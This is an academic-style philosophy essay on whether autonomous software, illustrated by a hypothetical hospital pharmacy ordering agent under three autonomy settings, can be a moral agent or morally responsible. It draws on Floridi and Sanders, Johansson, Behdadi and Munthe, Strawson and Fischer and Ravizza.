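The idea goes back to an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, in which Floridi and Sanders begin with the traditional division between moral evil, which people cause (such as war and torture), and natural evil (such as earthquakes and famine). They argue that autonomous software has produced a new kind of case that doesn't fit neatly into either category.

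People can respond to an accountable agent without blaming it. Floridi suggests three measures, modelled on the ways societies treat human wrongdoers: monitoring and modifying the agent, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and deleting it without a backup. He notes that antivirus programs already offer similar options for infected files. If the pharmacy agent orders the wrong batch, engineers could retrain, disconnect or delete it.

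But engineers would also repair or replace a burst pipe, and nobody calls the pipe a moral agent. Floridi himself compares re-engineering an artificial agent to building higher river banks to prevent a flood. The best reason to treat the pharmacy agent differently is that it learns. The fault may be in a rule that no programmer wrote and that the software learned from a month of unusual demand, so an investigator would have to examine the software's history as well as its makers' decisions. This is a good reason to identify the software as the source of the error, but less clearly a reason to call it a moral agent.

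In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) objects to the label "moral agent" because people have traditionally tied moral agency closely to responsibility. He prefers "quasi-moral agent" for a system that can reason about right and wrong and that people expect to behave well, but that can't be responsible. The pharmacy agent can't reason about right and wrong, so in Brey's terms it is only a "moral factor", something that helps to bring about a moral outcome, as a speed bump does.

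Some functionalists reject the separation of accountability from responsibility because they think machines could be responsible too. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that machines may one day be morally responsible for things no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish them. If he is right, perhaps only simpler machines are accountable without being responsible.

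### Judging machines as we judge people

Johansson (2010) also relies on behaviour but draws different conclusions from it. *The Functional Morality of Robots* argues that we should judge robots by the criteria we use for humans. To judge whether someone understood a moral situation, we look at what they did and listen to their reasons. Johansson would do the same for a robot, using a moral version of the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a written conversation. If the robot passed, she would hold it morally responsible for its actions.

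She argues that nobody can tell who really understands a moral situation and who only uses the words correctly. She also imagines a human mind transferred into a computer, and aliens who are actually robots. Her point is presumably that we wouldn't stop holding someone responsible just because we learned what they were made of.

Johansson allows that moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps even consciousness, but she would treat anything that shows the usual signs of these states as if it had them. Behdadi and Munthe call this an "as-if" approach. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, who change the definition of a moral agent, Johansson keeps the traditional one and says what evidence should be enough to apply it. Behdadi and Munthe point out that her approach weakens one argument for changing the definition, namely that consciousness is hard to observe. If we can identify moral agents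 by their behaviour while still requiring consciousness, that difficulty is no reason to drop the requirement.

Johansson's test is also harder to pass, and more follows from passing it. The pharmacy agent can meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria without explaining anything, but it would fail Johansson's test because it can't give a moral reason for choosing a batch.

A chatbot built on a language model would do much better, but that is also a problem for the test. Such a model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including people's explanations of their moral decisions, so a good explanation from it is weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a person. *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (2024) presents passing a test of this kind as sufficient for acting morally, though a machine that fails might still act morally. The worry about imitation bears on this claim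 because it concerns machines that pass.

Michael and Susan Anderson have a more practical standard. They think it is enough for machine ethics if a machine does the right thing and cites an acceptable principle for it. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes the same concern with machines' "actions rather than their metaphysical status". It also explains why choosing a principle is hard. A theory that looks only at consequences can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good, while critics accuse duty-based theories of ignoring consequences.

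Suppose an antibiotic runs short, and the pharmacy agent sends the last boxes to the ward with the sickest patients. If it could also cite the principle that preventing the most serious harm comes first, it might meet the Andersons' standard. Someone would still have to judge whether the choice was right and the principle acceptable. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) therefore urge AI researchers to respect ethicists' expertise.

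If the agent sent the boxes to the wrong ward, it would fail the Andersons' standard, but Floridi and Sanders would still count it as a moral agent, perhaps an evil one. The Andersons describe how a machine should behave, while Floridi and Sanders describe what kind of thing can do good or evil at all. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, the Andersons also require the machine to state a principle. But the Andersons don't think that meeting their standard makes the machine responsible, as Johansson does.

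### The designer's level

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the agent does. They argue that if the agent can't modify the table, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being that the user may miss. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

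Floridi could accept much of this, because he already says that learning software stops being an agent once we see its code. He could add that the same might be true of people, since a complete description of a brain might show that a person's learning is also a change of state under fixed rules. The designer's view would then show less about the difference between people and machines than Grodzinsky and colleagues suppose, although it would still show that the machine had a designer.

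Their other case is an agent that can modify its whole table. They accept that it might change so much that the designer's original intentions would no longer be visible at any level, and that it would then seem to satisfy Floridi and Sanders's conditions. But they argue that the designer would keep strong moral responsibility, because the limits the designer built in would strongly influence how the agent changed.

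This shows that designers can't excuse themselves by making software that rewrites itself, but it leaves open whether the software is a moral agent. A teacher who trained a pharmacist badly may share responsibility for the pharmacist's mistakes, but the pharmacist is still a moral agent. To show that the software isn't one, Grodzinsky and colleagues would need a further premise, such as Johnson's view that computers always remain products of human decisions.

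The objection is more damaging to one of the benefits Floridi claims for his theory. He says that when something evil happens, we could stop the endless search for a responsible individual and accept that its source may not be human. If the designer keeps strong responsibility, people should still look for the designer, even after finding that the software was the source. Floridi himself says that the creators of artificial agents have responsibilities for what they create.

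### Which level to use

Suppose the pharmacy agent runs under setting 1, and the pharmacist sometimes rejects its proposals. Her level of abstraction includes the proposals, her replies and the setting. At this level each order depends on her input, so one can infer that the software looks controlled. Even under setting 3, when the software orders alone, she can see that it does so only because someone has set the switch that way.

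A pharmacist approves or refuses every order from the ordering system, but a nurse on ward 6 sees only the stock and the deliveries. When ten boxes remain, a new delivery sometimes comes and sometimes doesn't. To the nurse, the pharmacist's refusals look like changes inside the system, much as a car seems to speed up by itself when nobody records the accelerator. The system therefore looks autonomous to the nurse.

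The software still meets the autonomy criterion at the pharmacist's level, because it revises its forecasts without her input. The levels differ in whether placing an order counts as something the system does by itself. The nurse even credits the system with decisions the pharmacist made.

The purpose of a description can sometimes settle which level to use. A nurse who wants to predict the next delivery may not need to know about the pharmacist, so the ward's level may be detailed enough. That level is too coarse for an investigator who wants to prevent another late treatment, because the investigator needs to know about the pharmacist to tell whether the remedy is better software, closer supervision or a different setting.

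But different purposes can require different levels of abstraction. An engineer looking for a fault in the code needs a level at which, according to Floridi, the software is not an agent. The hospital's managers may want to know whether they can trust the software's orders, which they can judge without looking at the code. If both purposes are legitimate, the software is an agent for the managers but not for the engineer. Floridi accepts that nothing is an agent independently of a level of abstraction. People who think the power to do wrong belongs to a thing itself will find this hard to accept.

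Floridi considers a level of abstraction that hides the code appropriate for most modern software, because users can't read the code. But then a company could apparently end its product's moral agency by publishing the code, without changing anything the product does. Access to the code changes what users can find out, but it's hard to see why it should affect whether the software can do wrong.

People may also choose a purpose that suits them. A hospital that wanted to avoid criticism could describe the ordering system at the nurse's level and leave out the switch that its managers had moved. A description used to judge wrongdoing should therefore normally include the switch, because someone chose its setting, and that choice may itself have been wrong.

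### The pharmacy agent under each setting

At a level of abstraction that includes the software's learning but not its code, the pharmacy agent meets the three criteria under settings 1, 2 and 3. It can also cause harm even when it only proposes orders, so by Floridi and Sanders's definition it is a moral agent under all three settings. If the level includes the code, it is not an agent under any of them.

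The setting does affect what the software is accountable for. Under setting 1, it proposes a wrong order and the pharmacist places it. Under setting 2, the software places the order, though her failure to object also contributes. Under setting 3, the software places the order without her.

The setting can even affect whether the software counts as good or evil. Suppose it makes 400 proposals in a month, three of them wrong, and the tolerance is again 0.4% of orders. Under setting 1, the pharmacist catches two of the errors, so one gets through (0.25%), which is within the tolerance. Under setting 2, which gives her an hour to object, she catches only one, so two get through (0.5%), which exceeds it.

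| Setting | Wrong proposals | Caught by the pharmacist | Wrong orders as a share of 400 proposals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25% | Good |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5% | Evil |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75% | Evil |

The verdict changes even though the software made the same mistakes each time. If the hospital measured wrong proposals instead of wrong orders, the figure would be 0.75% under every setting, and the software would count as evil even when the pharmacist caught most of its mistakes.

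## The normative approach, which asks whom to treat as a moral agent

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should replace the old question with that of how far to include machines in practices where people normally assume moral agency. For example, a hospital that classed its pharmacy agent as "evil" because two orders in 400 were wrong would still have to decide what to do about the agent. It could demand reasons for every order, put the software on probation, or name it in the incident report beside the pharmacist.

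### Why change the question

Behdadi and Munthe reviewed the debate between the standard and functionalist views and concluded that the two sides disagree less than they think, because they often mean different things by "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders would call the pharmacy agent a moral agent and Himma wouldn't, but all three agree that reprimanding it would be silly. Some writers assume that only moral agents can be responsible, while others assume that only responsible beings can be moral agents. A few think that a machine could be responsible without being a moral agent. Terms such as "quasi-responsibility" and "surrogate agency" have added to the confusion.

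Behdadi and Munthe also think that the standard view's requirements exclude fewer machines than its defenders suppose. Practical rationality, for example, is the ability to form preferences, collect facts, weigh them and act on the result. Stock-trading systems and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, seem to have this ability within their domains. Some critics say that a machine can't be the true source of its actions because people designed it. Behdadi and Munthe reply that a person's genes and upbringing also come from other people, so this argument may exclude humans too.

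Behdadi and Munthe accept that some real disagreement remains, since Johnson requires mental states for moral agency and Floridi and Sanders don't. They also complain that the debate gives people little help in deciding how to treat machines. This complaint goes too far. For example, Semler's argument that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to current AI systems is a reason to keep the pharmacist in charge when an antibiotic runs short. But besides a theory of agency, the argument needs the moral premise that it matters whether someone makes such a decision for moral reasons. Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to debate such premises directly.

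### What to weigh

Behdadi and Munthe would decide how far to include a machine by considering the value of its task, the harm it might do to others, and the wider social effects of sharing responsibility with it. They think people could do this without using the term "moral agent".

Suppose the hospital wants the pharmacy agent to divide scarce antibiotics between wards and to justify its decisions to the nurses. Colleagues normally do these things for one another. The software could compare every ward's needs at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty. But a bad decision could kill a patient. Nurses might also stop challenging decisions they would have challenged from a pharmacist, and pharmacists might get out of the habit of justifying their own.

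Behdadi and Munthe don't say how to weigh these considerations against each other, and they expect hard cases. A military system, for example, might be valuable only if it is independent enough to be dangerous. They also suggest that the best way to make some advanced machines both effective and controllable may be to let them learn and evaluate moral limits for themselves. People who worked closely with such machines might then start to wonder whether they could wrong the machines.

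When it is uncertain whether something is a moral agent, Behdadi and Munthe recommend erring towards inclusion. They think it is better to treat some things as moral agents when they aren't than to exclude real ones. Whether they are right depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let q be the probability that a system is a moral agent, E the cost of wrongly excluding it, and I the cost of wrongly including it. Excluding the system has an expected cost of qE, and including it has an expected cost of (1 − q)I. Inclusion is therefore better when

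q > I / (E + I)

If wrongly excluding a system is nine times as bad as wrongly including it, people should treat it as a moral agent once the probability that it is one exceeds 10%. If wrongly including it is four times as bad as wrongly excluding it, they should wait until that probability exceeds 80%.

Wrongly treating a machine as a moral agent does more harm in some practices than in others. Asking the pharmacy agent for its reasons does little harm even if it isn't a moral agent, because someone only has to read them. Letting it take the blame for a late treatment could do much more harm, because the hospital might then leave a dangerous procedure in place. So the precautionary argument may support including a machine in one practice but not in another.

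It is also unclear who would be hurt if a moral agent were wrongly denied that status. If the agent were not also a moral patient, the denial could not wrong it. The denial would instead hurt other people, such as a pharmacist who took all the blame for a decision that was partly the machine's.

### Strawson on resentment and responsibility

The idea of approaching responsibility through human practices owes much to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), he tried to explain responsibility without first settling whether determinism is true.

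Strawson began with what he called reactive attitudes, which include resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt. But she will resent the contempt in a way that she won't resent the accident, because resentment is a response to the attitude that someone's behaviour shows. It reflects a demand that other people treat us with some goodwill. Indignation reflects the same demand on behalf of someone else, and we feel guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves. Strawson held that to make this demand of people is to be prone to such attitudes towards them.

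There are two kinds of reason for not resenting an injury. One is an excuse, such as "She didn't know" or "She was pushed". The pharmacist who ordered the wrong batch because of a misprinted catalogue has an excuse. Her colleagues can accept it and still expect goodwill from her, because the excuse concerns only this injury.

The other kind, which later philosophers call an exemption, concerns the person. People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards a small child or someone who is severely deranged, seeing a person to manage, treat or train rather than resent. They can talk to such a person but only pretend to reason with them. People sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, perhaps to escape the strain of a relationship, but Strawson thinks they can't keep it up for long.

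On this account, the pharmacy agent seems more like someone exempt from blame than someone with an excuse. When it picks the wrong batch, it shows neither contempt nor concern for the patient. A nurse who resented it would be mistaken about what its behaviour meant. Floridi's proposals to monitor, modify and delete software all fit the objective attitude, which may be why they don't feel much like holding anyone responsible.

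Strawson argued that people suspend their resentment because of something particular about the person or the injury, not because they have concluded that the person's behaviour was determined. He also thought that human beings couldn't give up reactive attitudes such as resentment altogether, even if a theory implied that they should, because these attitudes are part of having ordinary relationships. If people did have a choice, he added, the rational way to make it would be to weigh the gains and losses to human life.

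People seem to have this choice about machines. Ordinary human life doesn't depend on resenting ordering software, and a hospital can decide whether to encourage its staff to treat the software as a colleague. Strawson's hypothetical test then becomes practical, and it is close to the one Behdadi and Munthe propose. But whatever the test's result, resentment doesn't fit a system that has no attitude towards anyone.

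### Extending the practice to machines

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) considers how people can and can't hold machines responsible. He starts from the concern that people often need to know who is responsible before they can permissibly practise medicine or fight a war, and that relying on AI may make it harder to tell.

A follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (Tigard, 2021), contrasts the idea that responsibility is a fact about a person, which others can discover, with the idea that it depends on how others respond to that person. Tigard treats these ideas as ends of a continuum and thinks few philosophers hold either in its pure form. He looks for responsibility mainly in the relationships within a moral community, and he thinks this community now includes artificial agents. In his view, our moral attitudes and practices come first and can adapt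 to new kinds of member, but machines aren't similar enough to us for him to conclude that they can be responsible in the same ways as people.

Tigard cites a 2016 news report in which a mother said that a security robot had injured her 16-month-old son at a shopping centre. Her anger at the robot would be natural at first. If she then learned that it could neither care about her son nor despise him, Strawson's account suggests that her resentment would no longer fit the robot, although it might fit the company that ran it. She could still demand that someone take the robot out of service. A practice adapted to machines might keep this demand for correction without the resentment that would accompany it if a human had injured the boy.

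One of Tigard's critics, Champagne, thinks the view of responsibility as an objective fact is too old to dislodge. Tigard answers by pointing to Strawson's enormous influence, but influence doesn't make a view correct. He also notes that Champagne sometimes writes as if a jury's verdict makes a defendant guilty, which would mean that guilt depends on a practice. That seems right about legal guilt, but convicting a woman of a theft she didn't commit changes how people treat her without making her morally responsible for it. A practice of holding machines responsible could go wrong in the same way.

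Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, makes responsibility depend even more on how things seem to people. He leaves open what robots are really like and studies how they appear to us and how this affects us. He argues that people are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to robots if, and only to the extent that, the robots appear similar to them.

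Judging by appearance avoids having to find out what goes on inside a machine, but manufacturers can design appearances. If the pharmacy agent had a human name and apologised warmly after each mistake, it would appear more like a person and so would seem to have more virtual responsibility, even though it would choose batches exactly as before. The word "virtual" makes this easier to accept because it doesn't imply that the software deserves blame. But the hospital would still need another way to decide whether to take the agent's apologies seriously.

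### Partners, dogs and children

Behdadi and Munthe credit Sven Nyholm with the proposal that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with, as people already do with one another. The shares needn't be equal. Under setting 2, the pharmacist and the software jointly produce an order, but she supervises the software and can stop it, and it has no such control over her. It would be reasonable to say that they ordered the drug together but to ask only her to justify the arrangement.

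John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people have bred and trained for particular jobs. A handler can correct a guide dog and rely on it at a road crossing without thinking that it understands traffic law. On this model, people should ascribe agency and responsibility to a machine to the degree that fits how its makers have designed and trained it to respond to people. Staff could correct the pharmacy agent about demand and suppliers, because it responds to those corrections, but they would achieve nothing by telling it that it had let a patient down.

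Behdadi and Munthe think that growing children may be a better comparison for very advanced machines that can develop themselves. Adults gradually expect more of a child and hold her more responsible. Strawson describes their treatment of her as a compromise between the objective attitude and the attitudes they have towards other adults, and says it shifts steadily towards how they treat adults. A parent who scolds a four-year-old for hitting her brother is partly training her and partly treating her as someone who has done wrong. Strawson compares this to a rehearsal that gradually becomes a real performance.

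Even after a hospital moves the pharmacy agent from setting 1 to setting 3 following three good months, the software is more like the dog than the child. Scolding helps the child become someone who understands why hitting is wrong. The software learns from its months of orders only how to order better, and more orders won't teach it why a late treatment matters.

Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, also compare machines to animals and to humans whose capacities are developing or diminished. They call today's robots and AI "semi-autonomous" because their ability to choose and act is limited in several ways. They conclude from the differences between these machines and the animals and humans that designers should give machines principles and restrictions that protect human interests. They add that this is permissible only if nobody aims to build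 machines with human-level autonomy. The condition makes sense, since it would be hard to justify raising a child solely to serve other people's interests.

### The demarcation problem

Any rule about whom to treat as a moral agent has to apply to humans as well as machines. A criterion that excludes machines may also exclude humans who ought to be included, and one broad enough to include all those humans may also include machines without good reason. Behdadi and Munthe call this the demarcation problem. Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to say which animals have moral status.

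Suppose the hospital wants a rule about who can be blamed for a wrong order, and wants it to exclude the pharmacy agent. It might start by requiring that anyone who can be blamed must be able to feel remorse. The software feels nothing, so this rule excludes it. But a pharmacist whose medication has numbed her emotions might skip a check because she can't be bothered, knowing that this is wrong but feeling no remorse. Most people would still blame her.

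The hospital could replace remorse with a criterion that the numbed pharmacist meets, such as changing one's behaviour after correction, but the pharmacy agent also meets it because it learns from orders that engineers mark as mistakes. The table applies several criteria to the software and to three humans: the numbed pharmacist, a colleague who lost the use of language after a stroke but still understands his work, and a newborn baby. Both the pharmacist and her colleague should be open to blame, but the baby should not.

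| Criterion | Pharmacy agent | Numbed pharmacist | Colleague after a stroke | Newborn baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can feel remorse | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can put moral reasons into words | No | Yes | No | No |
| Changes its behaviour after correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is human | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can understand why an act was wrong | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last criterion gives the right answer in all four cases. The criterion of being human excludes the software but includes the baby. It also doesn't explain why it is appropriate to blame anyone, and it would exclude an intelligent extraterrestrial just because of its species.

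The criterion of understanding also has hard cases. A ten-year-old or an adult with an intellectual disability may understand why it is wrong to steal a drug but not why it is wrong to falsify a stock record. A rule that put them wholly inside or outside the practice would treat them badly, so the hospital would have to ask what each person could understand about the particular act. Behdadi and Munthe allow that good moral reasons might justify excluding some humans whom people now include, and they are unsure how serious the demarcation problem is.

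This problem isn't very serious for the pharmacy agent, which falls far short of most of these criteria. It is harder for a chatbot that can explain in fluent moral language why a late treatment was wrong. If the hospital accepts such explanations from people as proof of understanding, it needs a reason to reject them from the chatbot, such as the worry about imitation that weakens Johansson's test.

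### Objections

Some philosophers have argued that people may hold a machine responsible if doing so is socially useful. An obvious objection is that usefulness doesn't make blame deserved. Blaming an innocent pharmacist might make everyone else more careful, but it would still be unjust. Behdadi and Munthe add that if social usefulness were enough, it might also justify holding infants responsible. Strawson also thought that the good effects of blame were the wrong sort of basis for it, though he accepted that people might have good reason to change a practice that turned out not to work.

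Defenders of the normative approach can reply that they needn't judge practices only by their effects. Whether someone deserves blame is itself a moral question, and they can give it as much weight as they like. This seems right, but it limits what the approach can achieve. If only those who deserve blame should receive it, we need to know what makes someone deserve it, and the standard view was partly an attempt to answer that.

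*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* raises a more basic problem, which is that it is hard even to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice. One answer is to divide the practice into parts: asking a machine for reasons, correcting it, restricting what it may do, and reprimanding it. The first three make sense for the pharmacy agent, but a reprimand doesn't. Someone could fairly object that those three are closer to quality control than to responsibility.

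A more practical worry is that treating machines as moral agents could shield the people who profit from them. If the incident report says that the software was responsible for the late treatment, the supplier may not have to explain why it sold software that couldn't recognise an unusual month, and the managers may not have to explain why they removed the pharmacist. Brey holds that a concept is useful if it highlights important aspects of a thing without obscuring others. By that standard, "responsible" would be a bad word for the software in this report, even if it drew attention to a real fault.

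The best reply is that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. When two nurses ignore an alarm, the second's negligence doesn't halve the first's. The hospital could therefore record the software's part in the error without reducing anyone else's. Behdadi and Munthe describe proposals to distribute responsibility among designers, users and investors, some of which depend on those people agreeing to accept it. They suggest asking instead how responsibility ought to be allocated, and accept that a state or regulator might enforce the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually blame humans less when a machine is involved, and the law determines who has to pay.

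The last objection is that the approach brings back the conditions it was supposed to set aside. The only criterion in the table that worked was the ability to understand why an act was wrong, which is close to one of Himma's conditions for moral agency. To apply it to a chatbot, the hospital would have to return to the argument about whether something without feelings can understand cruelty.

Behdadi and Munthe expect the old conditions to reappear as considerations in a moral argument, not as a test that something passes or fails once and for all. Each condition then matters only where a practice depends on it. A machine that gives reliable reasons could take part in a review of errors whether or not it is conscious, but it would need much more to deserve blame. This is an improvement for a hospital deciding about reviews, corrections and permissions. To decide whether the software deserves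 blame, however, the hospital must still ask what kind of mind the software has.

### The pharmacy agent's part in the practice

If a treatment is late under setting 1, the pharmacist's colleagues can ask her why she ordered the batch. The software's proposal may be part of her answer, or even a good excuse, but she has to give the answer herself.

Under setting 2, her colleagues will ask how she used her hour. Her answer depends on what the software showed her and when. The hospital therefore has a stronger reason than before to make the software display its reasoning clearly and record it.

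Under setting 3, anyone who wants to know why the hospital bought the batch has to start with the software's records. The hospital therefore has good reason to treat the software in some ways like a colleague who makes decisions alone. The hospital should require reasons for unusual orders, review the software's mistakes, and reduce its freedom to act alone if they continue. Reprimanding the software would still be pointless, but the managers who chose setting 3 can understand why the late treatment mattered, so they should have to explain why they let the software order alone.

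On the normative approach, the setting matters even though it doesn't change the software. The setting gives the software a role once held by someone who could answer for her decisions, and the hospital has to decide how much of that role software can fill.

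## Whether a change in autonomy can change moral agency

Giving software a role that a pharmacist used to fill doesn't change what the software understands. Under both the standard view and Floridi and Sanders's view, whether the pharmacy agent is a moral agent doesn't depend on which of the three settings it has. Someone might still suspect that a large enough change in autonomy would make a machine a moral agent, or that nothing can be a moral agent while someone else controls it.

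### Latitude without moral agency, and the reverse

A nurse who gives chemotherapy may have almost no latitude. A protocol fixes the drug, the dose and the order of the checks, and a colleague has to confirm each step. She is still fully a moral agent. She does wrong if she signs for a check she skipped, and she deserves credit if she stops because the name on the bag isn't the patient's.

Latitude is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral agency. It is not sufficient because a robot vacuum cleaner has plenty of latitude, since nobody approves its route, yet if it sucks up an earring, it has caused a loss but done nothing wrong.

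The nurse could still break the protocol. Her ability to see that an instruction is wrong and refuse to follow it is part of her capacity, not her latitude, and she keeps it however strict the protocol becomes.

The vacuum cleaner would understand no more about why damage matters if its latitude extended beyond floors. This would be true even if its owner let it order its own spare parts with no limit on spending, which would allow it to do much more damage.

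### What latitude can change

Latitude can affect how much control someone has over a particular act. Suppose the nurse suspects that the dose in the protocol is too high for one patient. To change it, she would have to wake the duty doctor, delay the treatment and risk a complaint. A senior nurse on the next ward is allowed to reduce doses herself. If both give the full dose despite their doubts, and both patients are harmed, the senior nurse seems more to blame. The two nurses are moral agents to the same degree, but the senior nurse could have prevented the harm much more easily.

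Latitude also affects what other people can learn about someone's capacity. Suppose a hospital thinks a new nurse is equally likely to have good or poor judgement. Under the protocol, both kinds of nurse give the right dose, so the hospital learns almost nothing from a year of right doses. It then lets her decide some difficult cases alone. If nurses with good judgement get 90% of these cases right and nurses with poor judgement get 60% (invented figures), each right decision multiplies the odds that her judgement is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After five in a row, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. The hospital now has good reason to trust her, though her judgement may be no better than it was on her first day.

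This matters less for the pharmacy agent, because the hospital can already compare its proposals with the pharmacist's decisions under setting 1. Setting 3 may even produce less evidence, since nobody checks each order.

More autonomy comes closest to changing moral agency itself when it gives an agent practice. People often develop judgement by using it, so a trainee who never decides anything may never learn to decide well. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, think teenagers become more sensitive to moral reasons partly through life experience. If so, giving a young person more latitude can eventually make her more fully a moral agent.

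Practice can change software too. Discussing Boden's analysis, Wheeler notes that two systems that start with the same learning mechanisms may respond differently to the same situation after different experiences. Two copies of the pharmacy agent could diverge in this way, though both would learn only how to order better. The copy under setting 1 would learn from the pharmacist's refusals, while the copy under setting 3 would learn only from what happened to its orders.

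A machine that could learn about right and wrong might benefit from more freedom, as a teenager does. Even then, its improved understanding, rather than the freedom, would make it a moral agent. If it could gain the same understanding under close supervision, as many trainees do, it would not need the extra freedom.

### A test for control

In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the control that responsibility requires. On their account, a person has this control if the process that actually produces her act, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons and is her own. They call this process a "mechanism".

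Responding to reasons has two parts. One is that the mechanism must be receptive, meaning that the person recognises reasons in a pattern that makes sense to someone who knows her beliefs and values. Coates and Swenson give the example of a man who treats a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't treat a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason. He isn't receptive in this sense, because he evidently hasn't grasped why the price matters. Some of the reasons the person recognises must also be moral ones.

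The mechanism must also be reactive, meaning that in at least one possible scenario where the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same mechanism would lead her to act on that reason. This is a weak requirement, and some philosophers would strengthen it.

The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is meant to exclude cases such as hypnosis and brainwashing. Fischer, whom Gudmunsen quotes, explains that someone could respond to reasons only because others had secretly made her do so, by a method that bypassed her.

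The result of this test does not depend on what an agent is permitted to do. The chemotherapy nurse passes because she would stop if the label were wrong, and her reasons for stopping would make sense to her colleagues. The pharmacy agent is receptive to low stock and high prices but not to any moral reason, so it fails at every autonomy setting.

### Degrees of responsibility

Two people can meet the minimum standard for control and still deserve different amounts of blame. In one of Coates and Swenson's cases, Marcia promises to collect a friend from the airport but doesn't, because she is depressed and can hardly get off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has seen many times. Both meet the standard, because both knew they ought to go and would have left home if the building had been on fire, but Thomas seems much more to blame.

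Coates and Swenson explain the difference between Thomas and Marcia by asking how much would have had to change for each to act on a sufficient reason to go out. A slightly duller film might have been enough for Thomas, while Marcia would have needed something like a fire or a call offering her a million dollars. Philosophers call such alternatives possible worlds, and a world is nearer the more it resembles the actual one. On Coates and Swenson's account, the nearer the world in which a person's mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason, the more responsible she is.

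Receptivity comes in degrees too. Coates and Swenson imagine that Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, each rob a shop. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive. Alexandra is less responsible because she appreciates fewer of the moral reasons against robbery, and appreciates them less well.

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) agrees that blame comes in degrees but argues that even a very precise measure of responsiveness to reasons doesn't capture difficulty. She thinks degrees of blame and praise can depend partly on how difficult the right act would be and how much the person would have to sacrifice to do it.

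The example of the two nurses suggests why this might be right. Suppose that if they had felt slightly more certain, the junior nurse would have questioned the dose and the senior nurse would have reduced it. The nearest worlds in which they do the right thing are then about equally near. But the junior nurse would have risked a complaint and the senior nurse nothing, which seems to be a reason to blame the junior nurse less. Latitude matters here because it reduces what a person has to give up to do the right thing.

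The pharmacy agent gives up nothing when it changes an order, and nothing is difficult for it the way getting off the couch is difficult for Marcia. Setting 3 gives it more influence over what happens to patients but doesn't make it more responsible, because the agent falls short of the minimum that Marcia and Alexandra meet.

### Whether there has to be a threshold

If responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, it isn't obvious that responsibility requires a minimum degree of it. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as something one either has or lacks, and hold that only blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson keep a minimum but think responsibility also varies above it. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore called it potentially "disquieting" that his own theory left only degrees, with no clear division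 between responsible and non-responsible conduct.

The idea that a change in autonomy can change moral agency may be less troubling than it seems. A capacity that comes in degrees can still have a natural lower limit, which is having none of it. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, accepts that some actions are free and others aren't, and also that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons for or against it. People may still need to draw lines higher up for practical purposes. A disciplinary panel has to decide whether to hear a case, and it could reasonably draw the line in different places for falsifying records and for hitting a colleague.

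The pharmacy agent has no sensitivity to moral reasons, so we can assess it without knowing exactly where any such line falls. A chatbot that seems to recognise some moral reasons but misses others is harder to assess, because it might count as slightly sensitive to moral reasons or as only appearing to be.

If moral agency is graded, enough small increases in a machine's autonomy could make it a moral agent, provided that each increase also made it more sensitive to moral reasons. A hospital that removes the pharmacist's approval, then her veto, and then the spending limit increases its software's autonomy three times without making it more sensitive to moral reasons. A series of better models could be different, because each might respond to moral reasons that the previous one had missed.

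### Control held by someone else

Developers and users of AI systems usually keep some control over them. If someone else's control ruled out moral agency, removing that control might be enough to make a sufficiently capable machine a moral agent. The best way to test this is to take a person whose capacity isn't in doubt, such as a trainee pharmacist, and ask whether various kinds of control would stop her from being a moral agent.

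#### An unused power to stop the act

Suppose the trainee places orders herself, and her supervisor has an hour to cancel them. One day she orders the wrong batch because she can't be bothered to check, and the supervisor does nothing. The trainee is to blame. The supervisor may be too, but the trainee isn't excused because the supervisor could have cancelled the order.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible even if someone else could have ensured that she acted as she did. In the version that Coates and Swenson discuss, two people commit murder for the same reasons and in the same way. A neuroscientist is secretly ready to intervene in one of them if she shows any sign of changing her mind. She never does, so the neuroscientist never acts. The two murderers seem equally to blame, although one of them couldn't have avoided killing.

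The example is meant to refute the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman considers the reply that "could have acted otherwise" means different things in different contexts. On this reply, perhaps the murderer could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters for responsibility, even though she couldn't have in another sense. Kaiserman concludes that the reply is initially promising but fails.

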